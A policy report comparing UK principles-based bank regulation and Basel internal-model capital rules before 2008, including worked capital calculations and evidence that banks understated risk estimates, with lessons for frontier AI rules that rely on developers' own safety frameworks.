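# Principles-based financial regulation before 2008 and its lessons for AI rules that rely on developers' own risk judgments

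## What is being compared in bank regulation and AI rules

Under principles-based regulation, the regulator states broad aims and each firm works out how to meet them. Its best-known user was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's single financial regulator until 2013. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the FSA supervised banks largely through eleven broad principles and checks on their internal systems. Over the same period, international standards let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much loss-absorbing funding the law required of them. Some of those banks then collapsed or survived on public money. Rules for the most advanced AI systems now divide responsibility in a similar way. They require developers to assess and manage risk, but leave them much of the judgment about how to do it and how much risk to accept.

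### Why banks have to have capital

Many of a bank's depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while the mortgages and business loans that their deposits fund run for years. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, describes two dangers in this arrangement. So many borrowers may default that the bank's assets are worth less than its debts, which makes it insolvent. Or depositors and other lenders may all try to withdraw at once, in a run, and because the bank can't call in its loans, it has to sell what it can at whatever price it gets. Each danger can cause the other, since doubts about solvency start runs and forced sales produce losses.

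Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay, mainly money from shareholders and retained profits. Farag and colleagues warn against the common phrase "holding" capital, which suggests cash in a vault. The bank lends or invests this money like the rest of its funding, but capital can absorb losses without leaving any creditor short. For example, a bank with £100 of assets, £95 of debts and £5 of capital can lose £5 and still pay everyone it owes. If it loses £6, it cannot pay them all in full. These figures are invented, but banks usually have little capital relative to their debt.

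A bank covers its expected losses with the interest it charges. If it lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing, a rate slightly above 5% brings back the whole £100. Capital covers losses beyond the expected ones, such as those in a severe recession, when many borrowers default together and the property behind their loans also loses value. Past data are a poor guide to these larger losses, but any calculation of how much capital a bank needs must start from an estimate of them.

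Without regulation, banks tend to hold too little capital. A bank's failure interrupts payments and credit, and may frighten depositors at other banks that have similar loans or have lent to the failed one. Governments therefore insure deposits, lend in emergencies and sometimes bail banks out. Lenders who count on that support charge the bank less and watch it less closely, so the bank takes more risk with less capital than it otherwise would. When those risks lead to losses, taxpayers cover part of them.

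A capital requirement is the minimum funding from shareholders and similar sources that a bank must have to absorb losses. Riskier assets need more of it, so each loan has a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts in the calculation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators agree international standards, set the minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets in 1988, according to domain-b's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision news* (2004). For £100 million of loans with a risk weight of 50%, the sum is:

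£100 million × 50% × 8% = £4 million

A risk weight of 25% would cut the requirement to £2 million for the same loans. Whoever sets the risk weight therefore has a large influence on the requirement. The required percentage has also changed since. In December 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the UK's Financial Policy Committee judged that the right benchmark for the banking system was about 13%, counting only Tier 1 capital, the kind best able to absorb losses.

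### One duty written three ways

A rule, as used here, fixes in advance what a firm must or must not do. A principle is a broadly worded binding requirement that states an aim or standard and leaves the means to the firm. In *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, Black, Hopper and Band (2007) illustrated the difference by writing one duty in three forms and grading each form on four criteria. The duty requires a firm to promptly carry out customers' orders to buy or sell securities such as shares and bonds.

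| Form | Wording, in short | Easy to apply? | Fit to purpose | Certainty | Room for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | Carry out every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle | Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule | Carry out all customers' orders within one business day, subject to a list of definitions and exceptions | Low | High | High | High |

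Anyone can check whether a firm has followed the bright-line rule. But some customers would do better if the firm sold their securities gradually, which the rule forbids. A firm that finds the deadline inconvenient can escape the rule by bundling small orders until they pass 10,000. Order size is also a poor sign of which customers need protection.

The principle deals with both problems, because bundling orders to dodge a deadline is hardly fair treatment, while selling slowly for a customer's benefit may well be. But the firm has less certainty, because it cannot tell from the word "fairly" alone whether the regulator will agree with its reading. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, uses the term "interpretive risk" for the danger that the regulator will later reject a reading made in good faith.

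Drafters of the detailed rule try to combine the advantages of both. They define "customer", "order" and "business day", and they list when a firm may spread a large order over a longer period. If they choose the right criteria, the rule fits its purpose much better than the bright line. It is also harder to apply, and a list always leaves gaps that a determined firm can exploit.

These grades are the judgments of a legal scholar and two practising lawyers about a hypothetical rule, so they are only as reliable as the reasoning behind them. The detailed rule's high grade for certainty looks too generous, because Black argued a year later that precision helps only up to a point. After that, each added condition creates new gaps and possible inconsistencies, and readers become less sure how the rule applies to a particular case. In her view, certainty comes from a shared understanding between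 the regulator, the firm and any court or tribunal that decides disputes. Precise wording can help them reach that understanding but cannot replace it.

Real rulebooks mix principles with detailed rules, and Black recommends that they should, with principles on top and detailed rules beneath them where needed. Even the FSA's handbook ran to several thousand pages. A regime may deserve the label "principles-based" because principles dominate its rulebook, because its regulator works through dialogue, outcomes and firms' own systems, or for both reasons. The securities regulator in British Columbia rewrote its law around principles in 2004. The new law never came into force, but the regulator changed its style of supervision anyway, and Black describes the result as principles-based regulation without the principles.

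### Principles, process-based rules and internal models

Principles are only one way of leaving decisions to a firm, and discussions of 2008 often run them together with two other devices.

A process-based rule requires a firm to have and follow a procedure for assessing and managing risk, without fixing how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards to use. Black and colleagues describe the FSA's provisions on conflicts of interest in this way. Each firm had to review its business, find where conflicts might arise and put measures in place to manage them, with wide latitude over which measures to use. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour the same approach for AI. They say it usually includes an internal plan for identifying and monitoring risks, procedures to protect against them, and a record of the changes made, sometimes with an outside audit. As evidence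 that the approach has worked elsewhere, they cite a fall in toxic air pollution in US states that made companies plan how to prevent it, and a fall in foodborne illness after food producers had to plan for safety hazards. Both harms occur often enough to count from year to year, unlike the losses that destroy banks.

When a regulator relies on firms' procedures in this way, its supervisors examine a firm's internal management and control systems instead of its conduct directly. This is called meta-regulation, or management-based regulation. Its weakness, as Black observes, is that firms build their systems to serve their own ends, above all profit. Firms need regulation because those ends do not always match the regulator's.

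An internal model gives the firm's judgment a larger role in the law. It is a bank's own statistical model of its losses, which the regulator lets it use to calculate required capital. The Basel Committee first permitted this in 1996, under strict standards, for losses on traded assets such as shares, bonds and currencies, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. *Basel II* (2004) extended the idea to ordinary lending. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could put its own risk estimates into the committee's formula, and the result became part of its capital requirement. Even detailed, precisely worded regulation can therefore depend heavily on what the regulated firm believes about its own risks.

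In all three cases, the firm makes a judgment that the regulator would otherwise make. The usual justification is that the firm knows more because its managers see the products, customers and data every day, and that a regulator writing uniform requirements for hundreds of different businesses cannot keep up.

However, a mistaken judgment has different consequences under each approach. If a firm misjudges what a principle requires, the regulator can still find it in breach, at least in theory, because the principle sets a standard independent of the firm's opinion. Under a process-based rule, a firm can follow and document every step, decide to run a very large risk, and still be within the law. An internal model that underestimates a bank's losses is worse in one respect, because it lowers the legal minimum itself, so the bank passes the test with too little capital. Basel II gave supervisors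 a separate power to review whether a bank had enough capital for all its risks, but they had to notice the problem before they could use it.

### Frontier AI and the question for banking history

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2023 and 2024, these three published the first versions of their safety frameworks, which are written policies on how each company assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when those risks reach set levels. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments should at first regulate these companies mainly through principles, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and should make the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. They reasoned that the risks were poorly understood and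 changing quickly, that many safety practices were new, and that developers were better placed than regulators to improve those practices. They also assumed that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they paired the principles with oversight and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise.

The FSA had made part of this case for finance. According to Black's summary, it argued that a focus on outcomes would last longer than prescriptive rules in a fast-changing market, and that very detailed rules led firms to attend to the letter of the rules at the expense of their spirit.

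Terms are used as loosely in AI as in finance. Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat "management-based" and "principle-based" regulation as near synonyms and that others object. One of their example rules would require developers to evaluate frontier systems for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. This is closer to a process-based rule, because as worded it would let the developer choose the tests and decide what result is good enough. The difference affects which part of the banking record is relevant. A bank that failed because its model understated its losses is evidence about internal models, but it is little evidence about whether "treat customers fairly" is a good way to write a requirement.

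This report uses the banking record to examine what happens when regulators rely on a firm's own risk judgment. The main events run from 1986 to 2013. The dates of the Basel standards follow O'Reilly's *A Brief History of the Basel Framework*. Black and colleagues date the UK's first set of financial principles to 1990, but Black's later article dates it to 1992.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | The UK's Financial Services Act divides oversight of investment business between the Securities and Investments Board and self-regulatory industry bodies |
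| July 1988 | The Basel Committee publishes its first capital accord |
| 1990 or 1992 | The Securities and Investments Board issues ten principles, the forerunners of the FSA's eleven |
| January 1996 | The Basel Committee lets banks use internal models for losses on traded assets |
| 2000 | Parliament passes the Financial Services and Markets Act, the basis of the FSA's powers |
| June 2004 | The Basel Committee releases Basel II |
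| April 2007 | The FSA sets out its plans for "more principles-based" regulation |
| September 2007 | Depositors run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank |
| Autumn 2008 | Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, fails, and the UK government rescues Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) |
| April 2013 | The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, takes over responsibility for the soundness of individual banks after the break-up of the FSA |

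## How the UK regulator put principles into practice

### From ten principles to eleven

The FSA's principles began as a way to settle a dispute between regulators. The Financial Services Act of 1986 required anyone carrying on investment business in the UK to be authorised, but it split the job of regulating them between the Securities and Investments Board (SIB) and the self-regulating industry bodies that the SIB recognised. Each body wrote rules for one kind of firm, such as fund managers or securities dealers. The Act left it unclear who had final authority over those rules. According to Black, an industry body's rules had to protect investors as well as the SIB's own rules did, but once the SIB had recognised a body, it could not order changes. It could only withdraw recognition, a drastic step that Black calls the nuclear option.

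After long arguments, the government changed the law. It announced in Parliament that the SIB would be able to issue general principles, and that the industry bodies would have to adopt them along with any detailed rules the SIB designated (Hansard, 1989). In return, the government relaxed the test for recognising an industry body, whose rules now had to give only "adequate" protection. Under the *Companies Act 1989*, a firm that breached a principle could lose its authorisation, but investors gained no right to sue over the breach. The SIB then issued ten principles and forty "core" rules (Black, 1993, *Regulators as Rule Makers*). Black later wrote that the SIB issued the principles mainly to establish its authority over the industry bodies, and only partly for flexibility and the other advantages now associated with principles.

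The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which succeeded the SIB, built on the ten earlier principles and adopted eleven in June 2001. The table gives shortened versions of the eleven, based on the FSA's *Principles for Businesses Instrument 2001*.

| No. | Subject | What a firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrity | Conduct its business with integrity |
| 2 | Skill, care and diligence | Conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence |
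| 3 | Management and control | Take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs, with adequate risk management systems |
| 4 | Financial prudence | Maintain adequate financial resources |
| 5 | Market conduct | Observe proper standards of market conduct |
| 6 | Customers' interests | Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly |
| 7 | Communications | Give clients information that is clear, fair and not misleading |
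| 8 | Conflicts of interest | Manage conflicts fairly |
| 9 | Relationships of trust | Take reasonable care that its advice suits customers entitled to rely on it |
| 10 | Clients' assets | Arrange adequate protection for assets in its care |
| 11 | Relations with regulators | Be open and cooperative, and disclose what the FSA would reasonably expect to know |

Principles 3 and 4 bear most directly on whether a bank survives. Neither contains a number, so a supervisor had to decide what counted as "adequate" before relying on them against a bank. The FSA also had to show that a firm was at fault before it could penalise a breach.

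### The 2007 paper and the contest with New York

On 23 April 2007 the FSA published *Principles-based Regulation: Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter*, which gave four reasons for relying more on principles. Two, durability and attention to the spirit of the rules, appear above. The others were that senior managers and small firms could understand principles more easily than a mass of detail, and that detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the misselling of financial products to the public. The UK had had principles alongside its detailed rules since the early 1990s, which weakens the last reason, because the misselling that continued was a failure of both.

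Firms mostly welcomed the paper. The Financial Services Practitioner Panel's *The Practitioner Panel welcomes FSA paper on Principles-based regulation* recalls that the industry had been asking the FSA to explain what it meant by the term. Compliance Week reported that the FSA intended to reassess 80% of its rules by the end of 2008. According to Investment Executive, its new rulebook on dealing with customers was to be about half as long as the old one. The FSA had already cut its money-laundering rules to two pages, although Black points out that most of what it removed had only repeated the law or the industry's own guidance. The full handbook still ran to thousands of pages, partly because European Union law required much of the remaining detail.

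Under the paper, firms that the FSA considered well controlled and well managed could also be rewarded with lighter supervision and possibly lower capital requirements, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*. If the FSA overestimated how well a firm was managed, the firm could therefore have both less supervision and less capital when something went wrong.

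Besides the official reasons, competition between London and New York for international financial business also contributed to the enthusiasm for principles. Each city's supporters used its style of regulation as a selling point. In 2007 the consultancy McKinsey, in a report for New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer, recommended that the US adopt one set of principles for its regulators and another for firms. The US Treasury Secretary, Hank Paulson, also suggested moving towards the British approach. But Roel Campos, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that 30% of companies joining London's junior stock market, AIM, were gone within a year, and that this felt "like a casino" to him. He later complained that the press had taken his words out of context.

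The label "principles-based" sometimes mattered more than the rules behind it. Black cites a study by the legal scholar David Kershaw of accounting regulation after the collapse of Enron, the US energy company. The relevant provisions in Britain and the US were almost identical, but British accounting regulators escaped much of the political damage that their American counterparts suffered, partly because they could describe their approach as principles-based.

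British politicians also wanted regulation to be "light touch". Adair Turner, the FSA's incoming chairman, told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that the FSA had been under pressure to explain why it was so "heavy and intrusive", and that nobody had pressed it to look harder at banks' business models. He was defending an organisation under heavy criticism, but his account is consistent with Black's description, a year earlier, of principles as a weapon in the battle for business.

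Other countries took up the idea in different ways. The US Treasury's 2008 *Blueprint for a Modernized Financial Regulatory Structure* formally proposed what Paulson had suggested, along with merging the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The commission regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. It resisted the merger, partly because it had long regulated through principles and expected the SEC's more detailed approach to replace them. Investment Executive reported in 2009 that officials in British Columbia, where the regulator had changed its supervision without its new law, had come to prefer the term "outcomes-based". Japan's financial regulator was still looking for the right balance between principles and rules in June 2009, a few months after the FSA began to drop the "principles-based" label.

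### Principles in the rulebook and in supervision

Regulators with such different rulebooks could all call themselves principles-based because the term can describe either a rulebook or a style of supervision. In 2008 Black called these the "formal" and "substantive" forms, and used "full" for a regime with both. A full regime becomes "polycentric" when people other than the regulator and the firm help to decide what the principles mean. For example, every company on AIM had to retain an approved adviser, whose job included explaining what the market's broadly worded rules required. The FSA also endorsed some guidance written by trade associations. Firms that followed it had some protection against enforcement, and the FSA promised not to hold departures from it against them.

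*The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2010) rearranged these forms using two distinctions. The first is between formal and substantive, as before. The second is between "dyadic" regulation, in which a regulator deals directly with a firm, and polycentric regulation, which now also covers principles that regulators use to govern other regulators. "Full" is no longer a separate type, since a regime can be both formal and substantive. The newer scheme fits the history better because the SIB wrote its ten principles largely to control other rule-makers, and the international committees that set standards for national regulators use principles in the same way.

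The distinction between formal and substantive principles-based regulation is more useful for understanding the banking record, because a regulator can apply one rulebook to all firms and still supervise them very differently. Black lists five working practices that make up the substantive form, and a regime may have only some of them.

The regulator and the firm continually discuss what a principle requires in particular circumstances, and they settle disagreements by asking what the principle is for. Any reading they agree on has to serve that purpose, so they cannot choose one just because it suits them both. Consultants and advisers often take part, but Black notes that consumers, the people the principles protect, rarely do.

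Enforcement has to suit this conversation. If a regulator punished every small breach, firms would demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and those rules would soon replace the principles. Black therefore expects a regulator to negotiate first and raise the penalties if the firm does not improve, an approach known as responsive regulation. It works best with firms that know what they should do and are inclined to do it. For a firm that neither knows nor cares, a bright-line rule works better because it leaves nothing to discuss.

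Supervisors also look at outcomes, described in words such as "fairly" instead of numbers. Black and colleagues give an example of how a numerical target can fail. British local councils once had a target for the share of the rubbish they collected that was recyclable. They sorted out the recyclable rubbish and then burned it, so the government had to rewrite the target. A duty to act fairly is harder to evade in this way, although compliance is also harder to measure.

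Under principles-based regulation, firms have to do more of the interpretation themselves, deciding how each principle applies to their business. Firms ask for more specific guidance, but regulators do not want to become unpaid consultants. Both need staff who can make and defend a judgment.

The remaining practice is meta-regulation, described earlier, in which the regulator deliberately relies on firms' internal systems. Every regulator does this to some extent, since inspectors cannot watch firms constantly. In Black's version, however, supervisors check the results these systems produce as well as how they look on paper. Checking results is much more demanding, and the FSA did not do it for all firms.

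### The Citigroup bond trades

The Financial Services Authority's (FSA) best-known penalty based on principles alone followed a few minutes of trading in London on 2 August 2004. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2005) to Citigroup, the bank had encouraged its European government bond desk to earn more by taking more risk with the bank's own money. The traders saw an opportunity on MTS, an electronic market whose rules required dealers to post firm offers to buy and sell for minimum periods each day. The offers to buy added up to a very large sum, and the traders adapted their software to accept almost all of them at once, a plan they nicknamed "Dr Evil".

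That morning the traders bought 66,214 futures contracts on government bonds in a little over an hour. Futures and bond prices are closely linked, and both rose. They then sent 188 orders to sell bonds within 18 seconds. On MTS they sold bonds with a face value of about €11.3 billion, close to a normal day's trading on the whole platform. Across all markets they sold €12.9 billion, more than the €8–9 billion they had planned, because they had assumed that at least a fifth of their orders would fail and had sent some orders again, mistakenly thinking the first batch had not gone through. About an hour later they bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The strategy made a profit of £9.96 million.

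Within minutes, the total on offer for the bonds they had targeted fell from about €12.4 billion to €195 million. Trading in the most popular bonds recovered by early afternoon, but some dealers withdrew their quotes for up to three days.

No rule forbade the strategy, but the FSA found that Citigroup had breached Principle 2 because it had not properly considered the likely effect on MTS or set a clear limit on the size of the trade. The bank had also breached Principle 3 because its compliance, legal and independent risk staff had never reviewed the plan. The FSA took away the £9.96 million profit and added a £4 million fine. It described the bank as careless but not reckless, and took no action against individuals.

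Black thinks the case shows a major advantage of principles, because nobody who wrote the rules had imagined this strategy and the FSA could not have acted with only specific rules. Critics thought the FSA had taken the easy way out. Varma, in *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense*, argued that it lacked either the evidence or the courage to accuse the bank of market manipulation, and so imposed a penalty that required no proof of a serious charge. GlobalCapital, in *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*, asked whether the same trade would have been acceptable if senior managers had considered it properly. The FSA's spokesperson would say only that the bank had been careless.

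The FSA's decision is limited because it does not define how much disruption is too much. Although the FSA enforced two principles, its findings concern how the bank reached its own decision, and they resemble those a regulator might make under a process-based rule. MTS, by contrast, introduced a bright-line rule two days after the trades. It capped sales at €1 billion in any two minutes or a fifth of recent average trading, whichever was greater, and kept the cap in force for about five weeks.

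The penalty was also a sign of a change in policy. In 1999 the FSA had assured investment banks that it would bring few cases for breach of a principle alone. The FSA's chief executive, John Tiner, withdrew that assurance in June 2006 (Black, 2007, *Principles based regulation*). The share of enforcement actions based solely on principles then rose from 30% in 2006–07 to 44% in 2007–08.

### Treating Customers Fairly and the large banks

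Under its Treating Customers Fairly programme, the FSA used a single principle, Principle 6, to examine firms before anything had visibly gone wrong, rather than waiting to penalise them after the damage was done. The programme began in the early 2000s with little more than encouragement. By 2006 the FSA had set out six outcomes and given firms until the end of March 2007 to start implementing their own programmes. Under these outcomes, firms were to make fair treatment central to their culture, sell products that met the needs of the groups they were sold to and performed as customers had been led to expect, and provide clear information and suitable advice throughout. They were also not to put unreasonable barriers in the way of customers who wanted to switch, claim or complain.

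Each firm had to decide what fair treatment meant in its business, look for places where it fell short, draw up a plan to fix them and collect evidence that the plan was working. The FSA then examined every stage of a product's life, including its design, the commission paid to sales staff and what happened after the sale. Regulators had seldom looked at product design before.

The FSA engaged with firms closely enough to argue with them over evidence. Some firms wanted to use customer surveys to prove that their products were suitable, but the FSA objected that financial products are hard to understand, so a customer can be satisfied with an unsuitable one. Expectations also grew. Black and colleagues reported in 2007 that many firms were sending people posing as customers to test their sales staff, although the FSA did not require it. By 2010 Black was describing these checks as mandatory.

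The FSA did all this without writing a new rule, so it could adapt the programme quickly, but it could also avoid the public consultation and cost–benefit analysis that the law required for new rules. It is also unclear how well the programme worked. In 2008 Black thought it was too early to know whether it had reduced misselling, and in 2010 the new government complained that the FSA had paid too little attention to retail customers. The programme is good evidence that a regulator can supervise intensively from one vague sentence, but much weaker evidence that customers were better off.

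Supervisors treated large banks' wholesale business, which serves other financial institutions and big companies, differently. They concentrated on whether a bank had the right structures, procedures and reporting lines, and left its strategy to its managers. When a bank proposed someone for a senior post, the FSA checked mainly for criminal convictions, including driving offences, and paid much less attention to whether the person could do the job. The FSA devoted roughly 60% of its resources to supervising firms' conduct and 40% to supervising their soundness. Officials told Black that it reversed these proportions after the crisis.

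Black gives largely political reasons for the FSA's focus on retail customers. Britain had a long history of misselling to consumers, who are voters. Retail business also cannot easily move abroad, whereas London was competing hard for wholesale business that could. The drafting of the principles played a part too, because "customers" in Principle 6 meant only retail customers, which Black calls a deliberate quirk. But Principles 3 and 4, which required adequate risk management and financial resources, applied to every large bank. The FSA did not ask those banks to demonstrate that they met these requirements as persistently as it asked other firms to demonstrate fair treatment, although it could have.

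## How banks' own risk models set their capital, and what checks of them found

The FSA's Principle 4 required firms to maintain adequate financial resources but gave no figure. For banks, the figure came mainly from the Basel Committee's international standards. In 1988 regulators fixed almost every part of the calculation in advance, but by 2004 a large bank could supply most of the estimates that determined its legally required capital. Researchers have since compared such estimates with the actual results of the loans and trades, and with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers.

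### From fixed weights to banks' own estimates

Basel I, the 1988 accord, sorted a bank's assets into broad groups with fixed risk weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. Loans to companies had a weight of 100% and most home mortgages 50%. The bank didn't have to estimate anything, so a supervisor could check its capital requirement from a list of its assets.

Each group mixed good and bad risks. A loan to a weak company required no more capital than a loan to a strong one, although the weak company paid more interest, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by choosing the riskiest borrowers in each group. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), criticism of this problem led to Basel II, which tied capital more closely to the risk of each loan.

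The Basel Committee had already let banks use their own models for traded assets in 1996. For ordinary lending, Basel II offered a choice. Under the standardised approach, regulators still set the risk weights, in some cases using grades from credit rating agencies. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the Basel Committee let a bank use its own ratings of borrowers, subject to its supervisor's explicit approval. The bank's main estimates were:

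- **Probability of default (PD):** the share of borrowers with a given rating who default in an average year.
- **Loss given default (LGD):** the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover when a borrower defaults, after it has sold any collateral such as a house.
- **Exposure at default (EAD):** the amount that the borrower owes at that point.

The approach had two versions for company loans. A bank estimated only the probability of default (PD) in the foundation version and the other inputs as well in the advanced version.

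| Standard | What the bank supplies | What the regulator fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I, loans | The amount of each loan | The risk weight and the 8% minimum |
| 1996 amendment, traded assets | Its estimate of possible trading losses | The confidence level, the time horizon and a multiplier |
| Basel II, foundation version | PD | The formula and the other inputs |
| Basel II, advanced version and mortgages | PD, LGD and EAD | The formula, its confidence level and its correlations |

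### Value at risk and the 1996 backtest

The 1996 models produce a figure called value at risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day value at risk is £10 million at the 99% level, its model implies a loss of more than £10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not show whether the loss on such a day would be £11 million or £500 million.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) write in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that regulators calculated a capital requirement by multiplying a bank's 99% value at risk over ten days by at least three. The multiplier could rise to four if the bank's actual losses exceeded its estimates too often.

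Trading produces a profit or loss every day, so supervisors can check a model quickly. In a backtest, they compare each day's result with the value at risk the bank had reported, and count the days on which the loss was larger, known as exceptions. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Supervisors then place the bank in one of three zones based on its number of exceptions. The last column gives the chance that an accurate model would fall in each zone, if exceptions are independent.

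| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | Between 3 and 4 | 11% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | Less than 0.1% |

The test is better at clearing good models than at catching bad ones. If losses exceed a bank's estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for the year. The penalty is also delayed. A bank that understates its risk needs less capital today and is penalized only if exceptions later reveal the problem, when it may find it easier to raise money.

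### The formula for mortgages

Supervisors can't test mortgage estimates this way, because defaults are rare and a bank may need years to sell a house and count its loss. For loans, the Basel Committee therefore wrote the model itself and asked banks only for the inputs. The capital requirement for a mortgage is:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1−R)) − PD]

K is the required capital as a share of the amount owed. PD and LGD are the bank's estimates, written as decimals, so 1% is 0.01. R is the correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the general state of the economy. Regulators fixed it at 0.15 for mortgages. N is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a quantity following a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one falls below a given value. G is the inverse of N and turns a probability back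 into a value. For example, G(0.01) is about −2.33, because 1% of the bell curve lies below −2.33. The figure 0.999 is the confidence level, which regulators also fixed.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning. It starts from a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which borrowers default when their assets are worth less than they owe. Default depends partly on each borrower's luck and partly on the economy. In a large pool of loans, individual luck averages out, but a recession affects every borrower.

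G(PD) converts the bank's average default probability into a threshold for how badly things must go before a borrower defaults. Adding √R × G(0.999) shifts this threshold to fit an economy so bad that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years. Dividing by √(1−R) adjusts for the remaining risk specific to each borrower, and N turns the result back into a probability, which is the share of borrowers who would default in that very bad year. The formula then subtracts PD, because the bank should cover its expected losses from interest and provisions, and multiplies by LGD to convert defaults into losses.

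The formula assumes that a bank's loans are well spread, because the committee wanted the requirement for each loan to be the same whatever else the bank had lent. Taking the whole portfolio into account would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. Under the formula, a bank that lent almost entirely in one housing market therefore needed no more capital per mortgage than a diversified one. Its supervisor was supposed to notice the concentration and deal with it.

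Even the fixed numbers depended partly on banks. The committee derived the correlations for mortgages and other retail loans from supervisors' records of past losses and from large international banks' calculations of how much capital they needed. It chose 99.9% partly to leave room for errors in banks' estimates. For LGD, it considered a standard formula to convert average losses into losses in a downturn, but left the adjustment to the banks because it thought practice was developing too quickly.

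### A £100,000 mortgage

Suppose a bank has lent £100,000 and estimates that it would lose 15% of the debt if the borrower defaulted. With a PD of 1%, the calculation inside N is:

(−2.326 + 1.197) / 0.922 = −1.225

N(−1.225) is about 11.03%, so about 11% of such borrowers default in the very bad year, compared with 1% in an average year. Subtracting 1% and multiplying by 15% gives a requirement of 1.504% of the loan, or £1,504. Dividing 1.504% by the 8% minimum gives the equivalent risk weight of 18.8%. The same steps with other estimates give the following results.

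| Basis | Defaults in the very bad year | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Not used | 50% | £4,000 |
| PD of 2% | 17.6% | 29.3% | £2,345 |
| PD of 1% | 11.0% | 18.8% | £1,504 |
| PD of 0.5% | 6.7% | 11.7% | £935 |

If the bank changes its PD estimate from 1% to 0.5%, its requirement falls by £569, or 38%, though nothing about the borrower or the house has changed. The £4,000 required for one mortgage under Basel I can then support more than four. LGD has a more direct effect, because the requirement is proportional to it. If the bank also lowers its LGD estimate to 10%, the requirement falls to £624, less than a sixth of the Basel I figure.

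A fixed 50% may have been far too high for safe mortgages, so a large fall from £4,000 isn't in itself a mistake, but the lower figure leaves less room for error. Suppose the bank estimates a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 15%, and in the very bad year exactly 6.7% of loans default, the rate in the formula. If falling house prices make the bank lose 30% on each default instead of 15%, its losses come to about £2,020 for every £100,000 lent. It has £935 of capital and perhaps £75 from interest to cover them.

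The Basel Committee limited how far capital requirements could fall at first. For banks using the foundation version, the overall requirement could not drop below 95% of the old one in the year from the end of 2006. The floor was 90% the next year, when it also applied to banks using the advanced version, and 80% the year after.

### Approval and the use test

The approval process was demanding on paper. In Germany, according to Behn and colleagues, each bank first submitted a plan that divided its loans into portfolios and set a timetable of no more than five years for moving them to the new approach. Supervisors examined the models for each portfolio and delayed approval if a model had too little data behind it or performed poorly. After approval, the bank had to move the whole portfolio rather than pick individual loans. It also had to check its models against actual defaults every year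 and correct any that did not match.

Banks also had to show that they had used the models in their own business for at least three years. This was part of the "use test", which is meant to stop a bank from giving its supervisor one set of estimates and using another for its lending decisions. A bank that prices its loans on a poor estimate will lose money, so it has a reason to make the estimate accurate. The test's weakness is that low estimates began to save a bank capital only after approval, so three years of good results before then did not show whether its estimates would stay accurate.

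Supervisors also had too much work to check the models thoroughly. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors had to examine hundreds of models at different banks at once. In Britain, the FSA approved Northern Rock's models only a few months before depositors ran on the bank.

Ford (2009), in *New Governance in the Teeth of Human Frailty*, describes Basel II as essentially principles-based and argues that regulators relied on internal models that nobody had examined properly. Her label fits the approval process, in which a supervisor had to judge whether a model was suitable, but is much less apt for the capital formula, which is as exact as any bright-line rule.

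### When the estimate affected capital

German supervisors approved banks' models gradually, which created something close to an experiment. During the transition, a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some of its loans, while others still had fixed weights. The bank reported a probability of default (PD) for both kinds. Because many companies borrowed from more than one bank, Behn and colleagues could compare the PDs that two banks reported for the same company in the same year, when the estimate affected the capital requirement at only one of them. The two figures should have been similar, because a company that defaults on one loan is normally in default on all of them.

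The study used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million to companies, for the years 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample had applied to use their own models, but they accounted for about half of the loans. For the same company in the same year, estimates of the probability of default were 22–29% lower where they affected the bank's capital requirement. Correcting the median estimate for that gap would have raised the requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

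The averages for all the loans of these 45 banks show the same pattern.

| | Estimate set the capital requirement | Fixed weight set it |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average initial loss recorded | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

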